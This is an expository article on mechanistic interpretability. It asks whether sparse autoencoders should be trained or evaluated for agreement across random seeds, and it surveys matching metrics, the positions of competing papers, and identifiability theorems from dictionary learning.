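# Should sparse autoencoders be trained to agree across runs, or should their non-uniqueness be accepted?

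## What a sparse autoencoder learns and how two runs are compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, such as a language model. An activation is the vector of numbers that one layer of the larger network produces for one piece of input, such as a word. The SAE rewrites that vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary that it learns in training. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. They treat each dictionary vector, together with the unit that activates it, as a *feature*. They name features after the inputs that activate them, and sometimes edit a model by strengthening or removing a feature.

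Training starts from random numbers set by a "seed", and two runs that differ only in their seed can end with different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reported that only 30% of features were shared across seeds in an SAE with about 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B. Some researchers want agreement between runs to become a main goal of training and evaluation. Others think no single dictionary is the correct one and would rather check each claim against several. Both groups rely on measurements of agreement, and a figure like 30% depends heavily on what counts as "shared".

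### Why researchers decompose activations

A neuron is a single coordinate of a network's activation vector. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied one explanation. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. This causes interference, since one active concept looks like slight activity in many others. Interference does little harm when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

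Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in very small networks. They trained one to store five concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were often active, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. They said it was very unclear how far this carries over to large models.

If large models do store concepts this way, the right units are directions rather than neurons, and SAEs are an attempt to find those directions. The case for looking beyond neurons is less clear-cut than it once seemed, though, because Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's feedforward layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

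### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let $x$ be an activation vector with $m$ coordinates, and let the SAE have $d$ features, usually with $d$ much larger than $m$. The encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The result $f(x)$ is the *code*, a list of $d$ activations of which only a few differ from zero. The decoder then rebuilds the input:

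$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i(x)\,a_i.$$

The columns $a_1, \dots, a_d$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary. Each feature thus has two vectors attached to it: a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, which governs when the feature fires, and a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, which is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it does. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the loss small:

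$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x)).$$

The squared term measures reconstruction error. The penalty $S$ grows as the code becomes less sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss depends only on these two terms, so two different dictionaries that do equally well on both have the same loss.

The common types of SAE differ mostly in how they enforce sparsity. A ReLU SAE replaces negative encoder outputs with zero and penalizes the sum of the activations (the L1 norm). A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced the BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across a batch of $n$ inputs, so some inputs get more than $k$ features and others fewer. The Matryoshka SAE, from *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka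 Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025), trains nested dictionaries. The first few features must reconstruct the input on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them, up to the full dictionary.

ReLU SAEs also need a limit on the length of their dictionary vectors, and the usual choice is to fix each at length one. Otherwise, training could shrink every activation and lengthen every dictionary vector to match, which would lower the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

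### When two dictionaries count as the same

The same loophole shows why one cannot compare two dictionaries number by number. Doubling a dictionary vector and halving its activation changes nothing of substance. Nor does renumbering the features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore call two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ equivalent when

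$$A' = A P D,$$

where $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which rescales them. If the code changes from $f$ to $D^{-1}P^{\top}f$ at the same time, the two changes cancel and the product $Af$ stays the same. A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data and the training objective determine it up to such changes; the conditions for that are a mathematical question of their own.

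Entries of $D$ may be negative, so this definition also ignores sign. That is harmless when activations can take either sign. In ReLU and TopK SAEs as normally built, however, activations are never negative, so they cannot undo a flip in a dictionary vector's sign, and the flipped vector is a different feature. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, note that trained dictionaries often contain both a vector and its near opposite as separate entries. A comparison that ignores sign could wrongly match one with the other.

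Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the measuring procedure on a copy of each SAE with its features reordered and its dictionary vectors rescaled by positive factors, with the encoder adjusted to compensate. These changes do not count as differences under the uncontroversial part of the definition, so a sound comparison has to find the copy identical to the original.

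### Matching features between runs

Two real runs never satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers measure how close they come. They first compute the cosine similarity between every feature of one run and every feature of the other. Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between two vectors (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle), so differences in scale don't affect it. Since the features may be in a different order in each run, researchers then pair them one-to-one in the way that gives the highest total similarity.

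Pairing off the most similar features first does not always give the highest total similarity. Suppose feature $a_1$ has cosines of 0.90 and 0.80 with $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $a_2$ has cosines of 0.85 and 0.20 with the same two. Taking the best pair first matches $a_1$ with $b_1$ and leaves $a_2$ with $b_2$, for a total of 0.90 + 0.20 = 1.10. Matching $a_1$ with $b_2$ and $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, always finds the best total, but its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. EleutherAI, the research group where Paulo and Belrose did their work, reported that matching two dictionaries with 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

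*Dictionary agreement* is the mean cosine over the matched pairs. In the form that Song and colleagues use, with $\pi$ standing for a pairing,

$$\text{agreement}(A, A') = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{|\langle a_i, a'_{\pi(i)} \rangle|}{\lVert a_i \rVert\,\lVert a'_{\pi(i)} \rVert}.$$

With more than two runs, one averages over all pairs. Song and colleagues call this quantity PW-MCC, and Nelson and colleagues call it DCS.

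Some researchers instead match each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run, without requiring one-to-one pairs. This takes much less computation and scores each feature separately, but several features may be matched to the same one. In practice, the choice seems to matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, tried both rules on SAEs trained on the language model GPT-2, and the two sets of matched features overlapped by almost 98%.

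Unrelated dictionaries still score above zero, because each feature is compared with thousands of candidates. Activations in GPT-2 Small have 768 dimensions, where the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.04 of zero, but the nearest of 16,384 random directions to a given feature will have a cosine of about 0.14 with it. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, therefore reports the score of two random dictionaries of the same size as a reference.

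### Counting shared features

A mean cosine is hard to picture, so many papers report the share of features that reappear, usually with a cosine of 0.7 as the cut-off. Paulo and Belrose match the two runs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by dictionary vectors. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. They found that matched cosines fall into a high and a low cluster, which makes a cut-off between the two less arbitrary than it would be if the cosines were spread smoothly. EleutherAI justified the choice of 0.7 by noting that it excludes more than 99% of the features for which the two matchings disagree.

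Later work has kept the 0.7 threshold but often loosened the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues require only a dictionary cosine of at least 0.7 with the nearest neighbour, and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the loose and the strict count. Percentages from different papers are therefore comparable only when the rule is the same. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two directions at that angle are far closer than expected by chance in 768 dimensions, but they still differ substantially.

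The mean and the count can lead to different conclusions. In an example with four features, two pairs of runs, X and Y, have the following matched cosines between their dictionary vectors.

| | Matched cosines | Mean | Shared at 0.7 | Shared at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.26 | 0.80 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Y | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.80 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Dictionary agreement is 0.80 in both cases. In X, three features came back almost unchanged and the fourth has no real counterpart. In Y, every feature has a rough counterpart about 37 degrees away. This difference matters to a researcher who relies on one particular feature, but the mean doesn't show it. Counting matches gives an answer that depends on the threshold. At 0.7, all of Y's features match and only three of X's do, while at 0.9, three of X's still match and none of Y's do. Only the full list of cosines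 shows what happened, which is why *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) plots the distribution over individual features next to the averages.

### Why the codes need a measure of their own

The discussion so far concerns the directions in the dictionary. But researchers name features from the inputs on which they fire, and the code records which features fire on each input. *Code agreement* measures the extent to which two runs activate matched features on the same inputs.

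Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still encode an input differently. For example, a dictionary in the plane might contain the three vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The point $(1,1)$ is the sum of the first two, and it is also $\sqrt{2}$ times the third. An SAE that may use two features per input can reconstruct the point perfectly either way, and its encoder determines which way it uses. Dictionaries with many more vectors than dimensions allow many such choices, and Nelson and colleagues prove that a perfectly stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

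Li built an extreme case on purpose, by taking a trained SAE and moving the encoder rows to other features while leaving every dictionary vector in place. Each feature of this shuffled copy has a cosine of exactly 1 with its original, so dictionary agreement is perfect, yet the features now fire on different inputs. Li also gives a formula for how much a mismatch in firing matters. Let $c$ be the cosine between two matched dictionary vectors of length one, $\rho$ the cosine between the two features' activations across inputs, and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. The squared difference between what the two features add to the activations, relative to the size of what the first one adds, is

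$$1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

If the directions are identical and the strengths are equal ($c = r = 1$) but $\rho = 0.5$, the error is 1, the same as if the second run had no such feature.

The two common ways to measure code agreement both start from the matching by dictionary vectors. Nelson and colleagues divide the number of matched features active in both runs by the number active in either. If each run uses 40 features on an input and 20 of them match, the overlap is 20 out of 60, or one third. They also report the size of the difference between the two codes, to detect features that fire together at different strengths. Choi and colleagues correlate the activations of each matched pair across inputs and average the correlations. They call the result MCC, although the MCC in Song and colleagues' PW-MCC compares dictionaries.

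The gap between dictionary agreement and code agreement is also large in real SAEs. Choi and colleagues compared several types on CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. These included MP-SAE, which picks features one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, and iSAE, a variant of TopK that Nelson and colleagues designed for stability. Dictionary agreement was nearly equal, at 0.694 for MP-SAE and 0.683 for iSAE, but code agreement was 0.276 for MP-SAE and 0.588 for iSAE.

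### What varies between runs

Dictionaries differ for many reasons besides the seed, of which size is the best studied. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small model of children's stories. In the SAE with 300 features, a single feature fired on female words, including the name "Lily". In the one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a new feature fired on that name instead. Changing the sparsity level also changes which combinations of concepts get their own features, and changing the training data changes which concepts an SAE can find. Matryoshka SAEs were meant to reduce the problem of size by keeping general and specific features in one dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that they still do not guarantee the same features across runs or sparsity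 levels.

The dispute is mainly about seeds. Someone who picks a larger dictionary is looking for finer-grained features and can expect different results, but nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. Song and colleagues therefore held the data, the type of SAE and all its settings fixed, and varied only the randomness of training. Studies differ in what the seed controls. Paulo and Belrose changed the initial weights and showed both SAEs the same data in the same order, while Choi and colleagues let the seed change the order of the data too.

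Agreement between seeds also depends on the other sources of variation. Paulo and Belrose found that it falls as dictionaries grow, so a method that scores 0.85 with a small dictionary is not necessarily more consistent than one that scores 0.75 with a dictionary four times the size. Choi and colleagues complain that earlier studies of consistency differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training procedure, which makes their reported gains hard to compare.

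## The case for consistency as a goal and the case for accepting non-uniqueness

Researchers who want SAE runs to agree may be asking for any of three practices. The first is to *report* agreement, by training an SAE at least twice and publishing the agreement score next to the usual scores. The second is to *select* by agreement, by trying several types of SAE and several settings and keeping those whose runs agree best. The third is to *train* for agreement, by adding a loss term that rewards it or a constraint that forces it.

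Reporting agreement across runs takes compute but cannot make a dictionary worse. Using agreement to select a dictionary can lead to a worse choice, because agreement depends on more than quality. It falls as dictionaries grow, so always picking the highest score will favour small ones. It is also lower for rare features. Song and colleagues themselves warn that features for minority groups, low-resource languages or infrequent behaviours may recur less often, and that analysts may overlook them as a result.

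Training for agreement changes what an agreement score means. If runs agree without being trained to, the data and the loss probably explain it, but if the loss rewarded agreement, a high score may reflect only that reward. This is why critics call enforced agreement arbitrary. The easiest way to make runs agree is to start them from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed, and they suspect that another group's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models depended on this.

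### What Song and colleagues ask for

The main call for consistency exists in two versions, and the later one is weaker. In May 2025, Song, Muhamed and colleagues wrote in *Position* that the field should raise consistency "from a secondary concern to an essential evaluation criterion" and make it an active research priority. The version they published at ACL in July 2026 still has "Should Prioritize" in its title, but in the abstract they ask only that researchers report consistency as a standard measure alongside reconstruction and sparsity.

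In the 2026 version, Song and colleagues recommend the score to people who design SAEs, compare them or release them for others to use. They suggest that someone who applies an SAE once, with a fixed architecture, may do better to spend the money on longer training or a wider search over settings, but should then count the missing score as a limitation. They add that consistency is no substitute for faithfulness, because the same dictionary can appear in every run and still lead to plausible but wrong explanations of the model.

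Both versions of Song and colleagues' paper recommend using agreement between runs to select an SAE's settings, not only reporting it, and the 2026 conclusion still describes high consistency as "an achievable and necessary standard". They argue that researchers can't use reconstruction error to choose how many features a TopK SAE may use per input, because reconstruction keeps improving as that number rises. Agreement is lower at both extremes, so researchers can use it to choose a value in between. In their experiments on language models, Song and colleagues searched over settings for each type of SAE and kept the configuration with the highest agreement. Their published scores are therefore close to the best each type could do in that search, and someone who tunes for reconstruction should expect lower ones.

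Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 version of Song and colleagues' paper proposes adding a term to the training loss that rewards agreement. In 2025, they criticized an existing method that trains SAEs side by side and pushes them to align, saying that it addresses the effect and not the causes. They stressed that their own results needed no such mechanism. They mentioned "explicit consistency regularizers" only in a list of ideas for future research, and the 2026 list omits them. Objections to forcing SAEs to agree therefore do not apply to their proposal.

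### What agreement would be good for

The first argument for consistency is reproducibility. If each run produces a different dictionary, other researchers will struggle to replicate the explanations and circuits built on one of them. (A circuit is a part of a network, with its connections, that accounts for some behaviour.) The second argument is that interpreting thousands of features takes a lot of work, which has to start again with each new SAE unless features can be matched between runs.

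Publishing the trained SAE would meet much of this, because anyone could then rerun the analysis on the same features and reuse the labels, even if other seeds would have produced different features. But users can't tell from a published SAE whether a finding depends on the seed, and its labels don't carry over when somebody retrains it on new data. The 2025 version describes a case where consistency matters more than usual, in which a company trains an SAE on private data and releases only the dictionary and the explanations. Outsiders can't check an explanation against the data, so a feature's recurrence across several runs is one of the few signs that it is more than an accident of one run.

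The highest-stakes argument for consistency concerns named features, which researchers strengthen to steer models, remove to try to make them forget dangerous knowledge, and cite as evidence in safety claims. Song and colleagues say that all this work relies on the features being reasonably well defined, and that severe instability can turn its results into artefacts of the random seed. This concern applies to some uses more than others. If an engineer removes a feature and measures that the model no longer gives a certain kind of answer, that result still holds for that edit even if a second seed produces different features. But an auditor's claim that a model contains no feature for deception is about the model itself, so it fails if another run of the same SAE contains such a feature.

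Song and colleagues answer the same four objections in both versions of their paper (in an appendix in the 2026 version). Two of the objections are about priorities. One is that a focus on stability could stifle exploration. They reply that exploring with a single run "certainly has value", but that claims about causes or safety need a level of stability that someone has defined and checked. The other is that the field will converge on better methods by itself. They reply that instability often goes unreported and that shared benchmarks would speed up that progress. Both replies are reasonable, and neither requires assuming that one dictionary is correct.

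Their other two replies are weaker. Some researchers think consistency is out of reach because features are only a convenient way to divide up activations, and they point to findings that several incompatible explanations can fit one behaviour. Song and colleagues reply that high agreement is attainable, with a mean cosine of about 0.80, and that a convenient division is more useful when its parts are stable. This addresses the doubt about feasibility but not whether there is a single right division, since two runs may agree because they share a bias. The other objection is that work on low-level features distracts from circuits and larger structures. They reply that circuits built from features that change between runs are suspect. This is plausible, but stable features may still allow many different circuits.

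### Whether two different dictionaries can both be right

Nelson and colleagues start from the stronger premise that a model has a true mechanism, which they say mechanistic interpretability assumes. They argue that if two SAEs uncover different candidates for that mechanism, "they surely cannot both be correct", and they call identifiability a "bare minimum" for certain applications.

A construction from one of their own proofs is a good test of this premise. They take a plane inside the space of activations and describe it with two different pairs of vectors. In numbers, suppose that one run learns the features $a_1 = (1,0)$ and $a_2 = (0,1)$, and that another learns

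$$b_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(2,1), \qquad b_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}(1,2).$$

The activation $(4,5)$ is then

$$4\,a_1 + 5\,a_2 \;=\; \sqrt5\,b_1 + 2\sqrt5\,b_2 .$$

Both runs reconstruct it perfectly with two active features. Suppose the next layer of the network reads only the first coordinate, which is 4. The two runs then give different but correct descriptions of the same computation. The layer reads only $a_1$ in the first description, while in the second it reads both features, with weights $2/\sqrt5$ and $1/\sqrt5$, and gets $2 + 2 = 4$.

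Edits don't produce a contradiction either. Removing $a_1$ from the activation leaves $(0,5)$ and removing $b_1$ leaves $(2,4)$, but these are different edits, and each description correctly predicts the result of its own. The runs conflict only if someone adds a further claim, such as that $a_1$ is *the* variable the network uses, or that the layer depends on exactly one concept. If one analyst says this about $a_1$ and another says it about $b_1$, they cannot both be right. So the premise holds for claims that single out individual features as the model's own units, but not for claims about what the activations contain or what the next layer computes from them.

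Sparsity can also give a reason, beyond convention, to prefer the first dictionary in this example. The activation $(1,0)$ needs one feature in the first dictionary but both in the second, one of them with a negative coefficient, which ordinary ReLU and TopK SAEs do not allow. Sparsity therefore favours the first dictionary if many activations lie along the two axes. How far sparsity determines the dictionary in general is a mathematical question.

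Nelson and colleagues rely on the strong premise less than the quotation suggests. They treat an SAE as a statistical estimator and ask only whether repeated training gives nearly the same dictionary and codes. They say that nobody can test whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts without access to those concepts. They claim that stability between runs is a prerequisite, because a method whose runs disagree cannot be reliably finding one true dictionary. This is correct if there is such a dictionary. One of the runs may still have found it, but nobody could say which. Agreement between runs would not show that the dictionary is true, and they do not claim that it would.

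### Features as a useful division

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose drew the opposite conclusion from instability, and they kept it in the version of their paper published at ICLR in 2026. They wrote that an SAE's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space and that people should not treat them as a complete and universal list of what the model really uses. They were responding to other researchers' hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model and so let people check properties such as that it will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list, and a list that changes with the seed is unlikely to be complete.

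Paulo and Belrose also found that features missing from the other run are often meaningful. One feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A language model that saw only a description of this feature could tell with about 87% accuracy which texts activated it. The feature it was matched with in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and fired on something unrelated. Features that appeared in many runs were easier to interpret on average, but a researcher who kept only those would lose some meaningful ones. Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of feature discovery as dividing activation space into useful categories, which can be divided further.

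Paulo and Belrose's evidence supports their warning better than it supports their broader view that a dictionary is useful rather than correct. They attribute the differences between seeds to the loss having many local optima, points where training settles because every small change increases the loss. But such a loss can still have a single best solution that training fails to reach. Different seeds would then give different dictionaries even if there were a right one, whether or not any run had found it. Song and colleagues reply that better choices of architecture and training bring the runs closer together, which is evidence against the claim that instability is inevitable. Whether the dictionary the runs approach is more than useful remains open, and Paulo and Belrose's experiments were not designed to settle it.

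### No single size is the right one

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reached a similar conclusion by comparing dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their experiments test completeness and atomicity.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with a method called stitching, which inserts features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the feature has added information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had that information, which is now counted twice. Experiments on eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, found features of both kinds, so the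 smaller SAEs were missing some information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the closest feature in the SAE with 768 had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. On inputs where the "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice the rise in the larger one.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, because they can learn combinations of features instead of the simpler features themselves. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn all nine combinations and use only one, "blue square". The loss favours the larger SAE's code because it is sparser, although the six simple features are closer to what one would call basic units.

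To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the dictionary vectors of another SAE. The original SAE had 49,152 features, and the meta-SAE had 2,304, of which about four were active for each vector. The vector for "Einstein" split into parts that included science and scientists, famous people, Germany, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE's features closely resembled those of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Substituting the ordinary SAE's features and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse. When a language model was given descriptions of a vector's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to, it chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

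The Einstein example does not establish that the model treats Einstein as a composite concept. The meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors, and some of the rest may be specific to Einstein. Like any other SAE, the meta-SAE is also trained to represent its inputs as sparse combinations, whether or not the model treats the concept as composite. A model could have a separate unit for Einstein whose direction lies near those for physics and Germany simply because the topics are related. Leask and colleagues studied two language models and no very large SAEs, and they say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task, but their methods do not show which size that will be.

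Leask and colleagues' results count less against consistency between seeds than their paper's title suggests. Paulo and Belrose note that Leask and colleagues had found more than 90% of features shared between seeds in their fairly small ReLU SAEs. Even if seeds agreed perfectly at every size, dictionaries of different sizes would still differ. Song and colleagues argue that the search for canonical units presupposes some stability between runs, and that questions of completeness and atomicity come after it. Leask and colleagues' results do show that a feature found in every run is not necessarily a basic unit of the model.

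### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A stable dictionary would not settle how its features work together. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this question without SAEs, in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They then searched for explanations using the two common approaches in interpretability research.

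One way to explain a network is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. On average, there were about 536 ways to read a circuit's neurons as logic gates that were consistent with their activations. The other way is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", which have different intermediate steps. To test whether a group of neurons represents the result of such a step, researchers change the step's value in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the neurons, and check that the outputs still match. With just two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues found 159 placements in the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

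Larger networks made the problem worse. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. The researchers acknowledge that these toy networks differ drastically from large language models and that the problem may not carry over, but they say anyone who thinks it disappears at scale should show why.

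Some of the conflict comes from how Méloux and colleagues define incompatibility. They count two explanations as incompatible if they have the same aim and use the same kind of simplification, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Two placements need not contradict each other, since a network can hold the same value in two places, just as two pairs of vectors can describe one plane. Explanations that name different algorithms are harder to reconcile, because they describe different intermediate steps and both pass the causal test.

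This weakens the argument that stable features are a foundation for trustworthy circuits. These experiments produced multiple explanations even though the network was fixed and its units were neurons, which don't change with an SAE's seed. Agreement between SAEs would therefore remove one source of ambiguity but not this one.

Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the ambiguity must be removed. They describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model, and they recommend stating whether an explanation is meant for prediction or control. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. To choose a single explanation, they consider preferring the sparsest circuit, but they doubt that one extra node justifies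 rejecting a completely different explanation, and sparsity did not identify a single explanation in their experiments. They are more hopeful about testing each explanation in several ways and about stricter causal criteria, which would also require an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

### When usefulness is not enough

The comparison with mechanics works because the two formulations agree on every prediction. Explanations of neural networks have usually passed tests on only a limited set of inputs, and they may disagree on others. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base their reply to the pragmatic view on this limitation. They want researchers to state interpretability claims in the language of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. The version of pragmatism they address, set out by Neel Nanda and others in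 2025, judges methods by their performance on proxy tasks, which are chosen because success on them should help with some larger goal. Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy supports a stronger conclusion only if it rules out rival explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal.

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate how a claim can go beyond its evidence. Suppose that changing a model's activations at some layer makes it refuse harmful requests. This shows that the intervention changes refusals under the tested conditions, but not that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism or that the intervention will hold up against a new kind of attack. Similarly, an SAE's low loss and readable features don't establish that the features are the model's concepts, because several sparse dictionaries can reach similar losses. Joshi and colleagues examined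 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported.

A pragmatist can accept much of this and answer that the remedy is to test more, on inputs closer to those in real use. Joshi and colleagues grant that a method that works for unknown reasons may be good enough for exploration, but they say that in safety-critical uses people need to know in advance when it will stop working. A proof of identifiability helps with this, they argue, because it shows which assumptions, if false, would break the method. That is an advantage over trial and error, provided someone can check whether the assumptions hold for a large model's activations.

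They use "identifiability" to mean that the evidence narrows the possibilities to a class of explanations it cannot distinguish, so they are not defending one true dictionary. They expect different tasks to tolerate different classes. The last column of this table applies their proposal to the two dictionaries for one plane.

| Task | What the evidence must fix | Are $a_1, a_2$ and $b_1, b_2$ interchangeable? |
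|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two groups | The features up to an invertible linear mixing and a shift | Yes |
| Steering a concept | The subspace that belongs to the concept | Yes, if the concept occupies the whole plane |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | Each feature separately, up to order and scale | No |

Joshi and colleagues offer these as starting points and leave open which class is enough in practice. If these are roughly right, Nelson and colleagues' "bare minimum" applies to the last row, and a researcher who only needs a classifier can ignore most differences between runs.

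Their reply to pragmatism also does not favour agreement as such. If the sentiment of a text always changes together with its topic in the training data, every run may learn the same blend of the two as a feature. An analyst who looks at the feature's most positive examples may then call it "sentiment", which would be wrong even though the runs agree perfectly. Testing the feature on texts in which sentiment changes while the topic stays the same would reveal the mistake, but training with more seeds would not.

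## What the mathematics says about a unique dictionary

In the example of two dictionaries for one plane, the first was the sparser choice if many activations lay along its axes. Researchers in *dictionary learning*, a field older than SAEs, have proved a more general result: if data really are sparse combinations of some fixed vectors, then under certain conditions only one dictionary fits, up to order and scale. The theorems apply to language models only to the extent that real activations and real SAEs come close to meeting those conditions.

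### The spark condition

Suppose that each code may have at most $k$ nonzero entries. A dictionary $A$ satisfies the *spark condition* at sparsity $k$ if

$$A f = A f' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \qquad \text{for all } k\text{-sparse codes } f, f'.$$

The condition is that no activation has two different codes that each use $k$ features or fewer. Two such codes involve at most $2k$ features between them, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ dictionary vectors is linearly independent. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) express the same condition using the *spark*, the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of dictionary vectors. The spark must be larger than $2k$.

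The earlier dictionary of $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ has a spark of 3. It satisfies the condition for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$, which is why the point $(1,1)$ had two codes. A large dictionary can meet the condition only if the activations have at least $2k$ dimensions. Real SAEs easily have enough, since 64 active features need 128 dimensions and activations in GPT-2 Small have 768. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) shows that, with enough dimensions, a dictionary with randomly chosen entries meets the condition with probability 1.

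Checking whether a particular dictionary meets the spark condition is NP-hard. An easier test is whether the largest cosine between any two dictionary vectors, ignoring sign, is below $1/(2k-1)$. If it is, the spark condition holds. For $k=64$ the limit is 0.0079, but among any 16,384 vectors in 768 dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine of 0.035 or more. No dictionary of that size can pass the easier test, even if it meets the spark condition.

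### From unique codes to a unique dictionary

The spark condition concerns the codes for a dictionary that one already knows. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same condition also makes the dictionary unique if the data are varied enough. For $d$ features, there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{d}{k}^2$$

sparse codes with the following property. Take any dictionary $A$ that satisfies the spark condition and compute the $N$ activations. Then every dictionary of the same size that reproduces them exactly, using at most $k$ features each, equals $A$ up to order and scale, and its codes match too.

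The proof first identifies subspaces and then individual features. All activations built from the same $k$ features lie in one $k$-dimensional subspace. A rival dictionary has only $\binom{d}{k}$ sets of $k$ features, so if the data contain $k\binom{d}{k}$ activations built from the same original set, at least $k$ of them must share a set in the rival dictionary. That set then spans the same subspace as the original. Intersecting these subspaces gives the individual features. With $k=2$, for example, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 only in the line of feature 1, so the rival dictionary must also contain a feature along that line.

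Song and colleagues apply the theorem to TopK SAEs and list three conditions that together are sufficient:

1. Every code has exactly $k$ active features. TopK SAEs meet this by construction.
2. The reconstruction error is zero, or nearly so, on data that include the $N$ required activations.
3. The encoder approximately undoes the decoder, so that encoding $Af$ gives back $f$ for every $k$-sparse code $f$.

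The third condition, in its exact form, implies the spark condition. If $Af = Af'$, the encoder receives the same input and returns the same code, so $f = f'$. When all three conditions hold, any two TopK SAEs trained on the same data have the same dictionary up to order and scale.

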